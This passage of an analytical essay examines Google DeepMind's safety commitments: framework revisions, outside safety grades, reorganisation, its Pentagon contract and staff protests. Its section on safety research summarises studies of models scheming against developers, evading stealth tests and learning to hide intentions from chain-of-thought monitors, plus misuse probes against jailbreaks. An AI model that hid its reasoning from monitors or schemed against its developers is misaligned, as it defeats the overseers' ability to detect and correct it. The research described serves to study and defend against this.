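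One expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google had "effectively voided" its pause commitments. This is nearly true for development. Under version 3.1, Google can keep developing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse even if the deployment safeguards aren't ready, provided that the model's weights are secure enough. A reader can infer that development should stop if the weights aren't secure enough, but Google no longer says so. Google can also judge its security adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

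The charge is too strong if it is about releases. Google still says it will not release a model at a critical level until an internal body accepts the remaining risk, so a model that fails the review would be held back. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of its reviewers, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Google's text doesn't support that claim about its own plans, although Google decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

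California law may help explain the deletion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that the fines under SB 53 also apply when a large developer violates its own framework, though they add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines give a company a reason to remove promises it might not keep. There is no direct evidence that this was Google's reason, but version 3.0 appeared in the month the bill became law.

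Google removed its written provision for stopping alone. Four months later, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every other major company joined. The two positions are consistent, but a joint pause depends on rivals and governments, whereas Google could have kept the provision by itself.

### Who can stop a release

Version 1 did not name anyone who would decide. Version 2, which I read in an unofficial archive copy, AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), gives three examples of bodies that would approve response plans: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google removed these names in version 3.0. In version 3.1, Google says it has clearly defined who is responsible for what, but it does not name the people or bodies responsible.

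In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, calls the latest update "a meaningful improvement". The review praises the tracked levels as a way to address risks before they become severe. It also welcomes stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, including background checks and round-the-clock incident response. But it finds the governance section thin, because Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises Google for not saying when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive.

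Google had partly answered both complaints two months before version 3.1. Its *Progress Report* (2026) said that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, only gives advice. Google also said that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and had obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This was more outside involvement than its framework required.

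A forum that approves releases can presumably refuse one. But Google has not said who sits on the forum or who can overrule it, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal would stand if senior executives wanted the model released. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute complained that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". The institute recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Of the twelve companies' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic's described a position similar to the risk officer.

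### The argument about rivals' safeguards

Since version 2, Google has argued that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. Protection against theft is the clearest example. If a hostile state can steal an equally capable model from a careless company, Google's stronger security does little to protect society. For models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google DeepMind recommends security at level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

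In version 2, Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google dropped this condition in version 3.0, but it can now consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release one of its own. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

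This reasoning is sound for one release on its own, because attackers tend to use the least protected model. It becomes dangerous when every company reasons the same way, because each can then cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to strengthen its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. The argument is also weak for loss of control, because a rival's weak safeguards don't make a misaligned model inside Google safer. Google seems to accept this, since it doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against misalignment.

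Hassabis concluded in his July essay that if safeguards work only when everyone adopts them, the natural remedy is a rule that binds everyone. This is hard to reconcile with Google's opposition to several bills that would have bound its competitors too.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, gave Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025, below Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (33%) and Meta (22%). Google's score had fallen since October 2024. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said the score was comparatively low because the company made few solid commitments in its policies, despite some good safety research.

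In a December 2025 SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. This result weakens the defence that the field is too young for firmer commitments, because at least one company had already made each commitment counted in that score.

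The study measures what companies have written down. A company may be more careful than its documents require, as Google was with outside testing of Gemini 3, or less careful. But written commitments are the right way to judge whether Google has bound itself to act on its leaders' warnings.

### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent grades come from the Future of Life Institute. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and Google DeepMind and four others responded. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

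Google DeepMind came third with a C, scoring 2.01 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). OpenAI had overtaken it a year earlier, as the Future of Life Institute announced in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The table gives Google DeepMind's grades in the last three editions.

| Edition | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
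|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D+ | D- |
| December 2025 | C (2.08) | C+ | D |
| July 2026 | C (2.01) | C | D |

The existential safety grade covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company received more than a D+, and Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the extinction statement, received a D. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Google's best grade in 2026 was a B- for information sharing, and its C+ for risk assessment matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

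The reviewers also found a gap between what leaders say and what their companies do, especially at Google DeepMind. They contrasted Hassabis's public message with Google's political conduct, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". This finding rests mainly on the positions on legislation described earlier, so it is not independent evidence.

Small changes in these grades mean little. Reviewers, whose individual grades are confidential, choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the July 2026 panel had a new member and two new indicators. A fall of 0.07 could easily come from the weighting, the new member or the new indicators. The framework grade is also a poor guide to the dispute over a pause, because it rose from D+ to C+ in the first edition after Google deleted the hold in version 3.0 of the framework.

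The institute relies mostly on public information and companies' own answers, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims. A company with careful but secret practices would therefore score badly. The institute is also a campaigner, and its views influence what it counts. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Some reviewers are campaigners too, including David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement that Hassabis signed.

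These leanings could make all the grades harsher, but they do not obviously explain why Google trails Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI ranked the three companies in the same order in July 2025, but this only partly confirms the result because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The Index predates the Gemini 4 reports, which could improve Google's next grade for risk assessment but would not restore the sentence about putting development on hold.

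## How much influence safety staff have inside Google

Google has not said who can overrule the internal body that approves releases, so outsiders have to judge the influence of safety staff indirectly. They can look at the research those staff publish, how Google has changed the organisation around them, and what happened to written promises that became hard to keep.

### Safety research and its effect on Gemini

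DeepMind's safety research is its defenders' best evidence. The fullest statement of the programme is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alex Turner and colleagues, including Legg, published in April 2025. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, using AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. They also treat the model as a potentially hostile insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, so that a failure of training need not lead to disaster. The paper is a research agenda with many unsolved parts and does not commit Google to anything.

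Other work has directly affected how Google tests Gemini. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues built five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming against its developers. No frontier model did worryingly well at the time. Google now runs the tests on new Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed some of the awareness tests. As models pass more of the tests, the argument that they are incapable of scheming becomes weaker, and Google has to rely more on detecting scheming.

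One way to catch a model misbehaving is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Earlier experiments had cast doubt on this method, because models often gave reasons that had little to do with how they reached an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) repeated some of those experiments with harmful tasks hard enough that the models had to work through the steps in writing, where a monitor could see them. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

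Shah and Anca Dragan's September 2026 essay, which criticised the declining openness of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rests on the same idea. Google risks little by criticising a rival's model, but two of its senior safety researchers have now publicly set a standard that outsiders can also apply to Gemini.

DeepMind also gives away tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces people can often understand. They work on Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, and academics who couldn't afford to train them can use them. Their practical value for safety is less certain. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent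 in users' requests, and the team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

One of those simpler methods, the probe, is now part of Gemini, and this is the clearest case of safety research changing the product. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes often failed when a request was buried in a very long text. They designed probes that handled long text better and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, including jailbreaks. Probes take little compute, and pairing them with a second language model that also checks requests gave the best results for the compute used. According to the paper, its findings informed the probes Google has put into the public versions of Gemini.

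### Limits on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper exposing weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities.

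The papers by Emmons and Kramár both appeared after that report and describe weaknesses in defences that Google might want to use, so the limits have not stopped the safety teams from publishing such findings. But the limits make the published record a less reliable guide to Gemini's faults, because outsiders would not know about a blocked paper.

Even a complete record would be little evidence of who decides on launches. Good papers show that Google hires able people and pays for their time and computing power, but a company can do that and still overrule them whenever their findings would delay a product. The probes made Gemini safer with few drawbacks, so Google did not have to choose between following its safety staff's advice and keeping to its schedule. A launch that safety staff delayed against the wishes of the product teams would be better evidence of their authority, but Google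 has not published such a case. The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon comes closest, but safety was only one of the reasons given for it.

### The attempt to become independent

For several years after selling the company to Google, DeepMind's founders sought a legal guarantee of their authority. They negotiated for a separate legal structure with a partly independent board because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Sebastian Mallaby describes the negotiations in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of Hassabis.

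Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work whatever the people involved were like. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he could take part in decisions about safety issues. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

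His doubts about boards are reasonable, since boards can be captured or dismissed. But a role in Google's decisions protects safety only while the person who holds it has power and is willing to use it, and Google can replace that person.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the post of DeepMind chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wrote in a memo that Google had to "accelerate all this work", as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Three weeks earlier, Hassabis had written that the field was not giving itself enough time to get the next step right.

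*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence because nobody had replaced Hassabis as chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to Mountain View, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

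The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) described the change much as the engineers did. The reporting line also supports their account, because the person who runs DeepMind day to day now answers to Pichai, whose public statements contain far less about extreme risk than Hassabis's do. The effect on safety is harder to judge. The engineers complained mostly about burnout and falling behind in coding, and described no safety decision that had gone differently. Hassabis's influence over launches may have been modest well before August. Axios reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. One engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, although Google said he was often there.

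A smaller move affected safety work more directly. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Gemini for risks including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find dangers in new models.

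A reasonable argument for the move is that people who test Gemini may be freer to criticise it if they do not report to the people who build it. Banks separate their risk officers from their traders in the same way. But global affairs also has a reason to want reassuring results, because it has to defend Google's products to governments. A risk office that reported directly to the board would have avoided both conflicts of interest.

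### The promises about weapons

Nobody outside Google has seen it choose between going ahead with a launch and heeding a serious warning from its safety staff. Google's promises about weapons are the clearest known case of a written commitment that came under pressure.

Hassabis has said that the 2014 sale agreement barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published its AI Principles, which included bans on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind also signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that year. Later in 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles.

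On 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google removed both bans. Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles, under which Google considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. In a later interview, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". The general aim of doing more good than harm may well have stayed the same, but Google had dropped the list of things it would not do, which was the part outsiders could have used to show that it had broken a commitment.

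In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the permitted uses include mission planning and weapons targeting. Under the contract, some uses "should not" happen, but Turner considers that wording non-binding. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

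The contract clearly conflicts with the 2014 assurance as Hassabis described it, although that was an agreement between Google and the founders, who could have waived it. The contract is less clearly a breach of the 2018 pledge, because allowing any lawful use does not prove that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a lethal autonomous weapon, but Google did give up the means of ensuring that the Pentagon won't.

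### Turner's proposal

Turner worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years and co-wrote the 2025 research agenda. He spent early 2026 trying to prevent the deal. He says that senior managers kept telling him Google would not sign on such terms, and that he did not believe them.

He also tried to recruit Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge too. Turner organised a petition to Dean with about 250 signatures and helped persuade Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar terms. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had made some officials warier of relying on Google. For a while, the staff seem to have influenced the Pentagon more than they influenced Google.

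Turner's main effort was a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system. The contract would have ruled out uses such as autonomous targeting without human control while allowing others, such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed them by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the company's AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report.

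Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, and they referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner told the senior staff that they might not have that long and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They did not reply. News of the deal broke on 27 April, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat, because Google had not announced it internally. He left on 9 June.

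Turner was on the losing side of this dispute, he describes private messages that outsiders cannot check, and he admits he is guessing that Dean never threatened to resign. Hassabis also received the proposal less than four weeks before the news broke, which is very little time for a large company to adopt a new system of governance. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google's real choice was whether to walk away.

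Still, his account is specific, and its main outline fits the public record. If he is right about what managers told him, people senior to the safety researchers either did not know what Google was about to do or misjudged it, and neither suggests that those senior people had much say in it.

### Google's case

When Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles, they argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should work with governments to protect people and support national security. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state will have the strongest AI can sincerely hold this view. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, so Google had reason to expect that refusing would hurt it.

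Since removing the bans, Google has also stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, and Turner accepts that the review influenced the decision. But such a review works only when Google knows what a project is for. Under a contract that allows any lawful use of Gemini on classified networks, Google may never learn how the military uses it. In reply to the argument about democracies, Turner says Google could have worked with the American government and still excluded particular uses, as Anthropic tried to do.

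Selling AI to an army also differs from risking a catastrophe with it. A company could drop a ban on weapons work for reasons it finds honourable and still be strict about models that might help terrorists or escape human control. The pressures differ too, since a powerful customer wanted AI without limits on its military use, but no comparable customer is asking for a Gemini that helps with bioweapons. The weapons case is therefore weak evidence of how Google would respond to a dangerous test result. It is stronger evidence of how Google treats its own written rules, because Google removed the hold on development from its safety framework in much the same way.

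Turner thinks Gemini probably runs on military servers cut off from Google. If so, he argues, Google's staff cannot read the model's reasoning there for signs of deception. Unless the military trains people to do it, Gemini would be working in a highly sensitive setting without a safeguard that DeepMind's own researchers consider important. This is an inference about a secret installation, but it follows from DeepMind's research and deserves an answer from Google.

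### The letter, the resignations and the union

About 600 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal. The letter had no visible effect on the contract. Several people then resigned and publicly gave the deal as a reason. Turner is the only one known to be a safety researcher. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who officially left on 20 October, had worked on routing electricity through power grids. She also objected to Google's contracts with Israel. Dean left in August to found a company, and nothing public connects his departure to the pledge.

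Many DeepMind employees had signed a clause forbidding them to disparage Google for life, so the small number of public complaints from safety staff offers little reassurance. Dozens of the signatories joined an internal discussion of the clause, and one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Breese reported that in early November, after Liguori had spoken out, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). This is the clearest concession staff have won, and it may bring out more evidence about safety decisions in the next year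 or two.

The union drive has made slower progress. In May, two unions asked Google to recognise them for about 1,000 DeepMind staff in Britain. Google refused but offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks did not lead to recognition, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. A union official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of people it would cover at 1,200.

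The organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds. Google says bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday pay, not which contracts or technologies people work on. British law largely supports Google's position, because a union that wins recognition through the committee gains the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff who won the ballot would still need Google's agreement, or a credible threat to strike or leave, to have any say over a military contract or the launch of a model.
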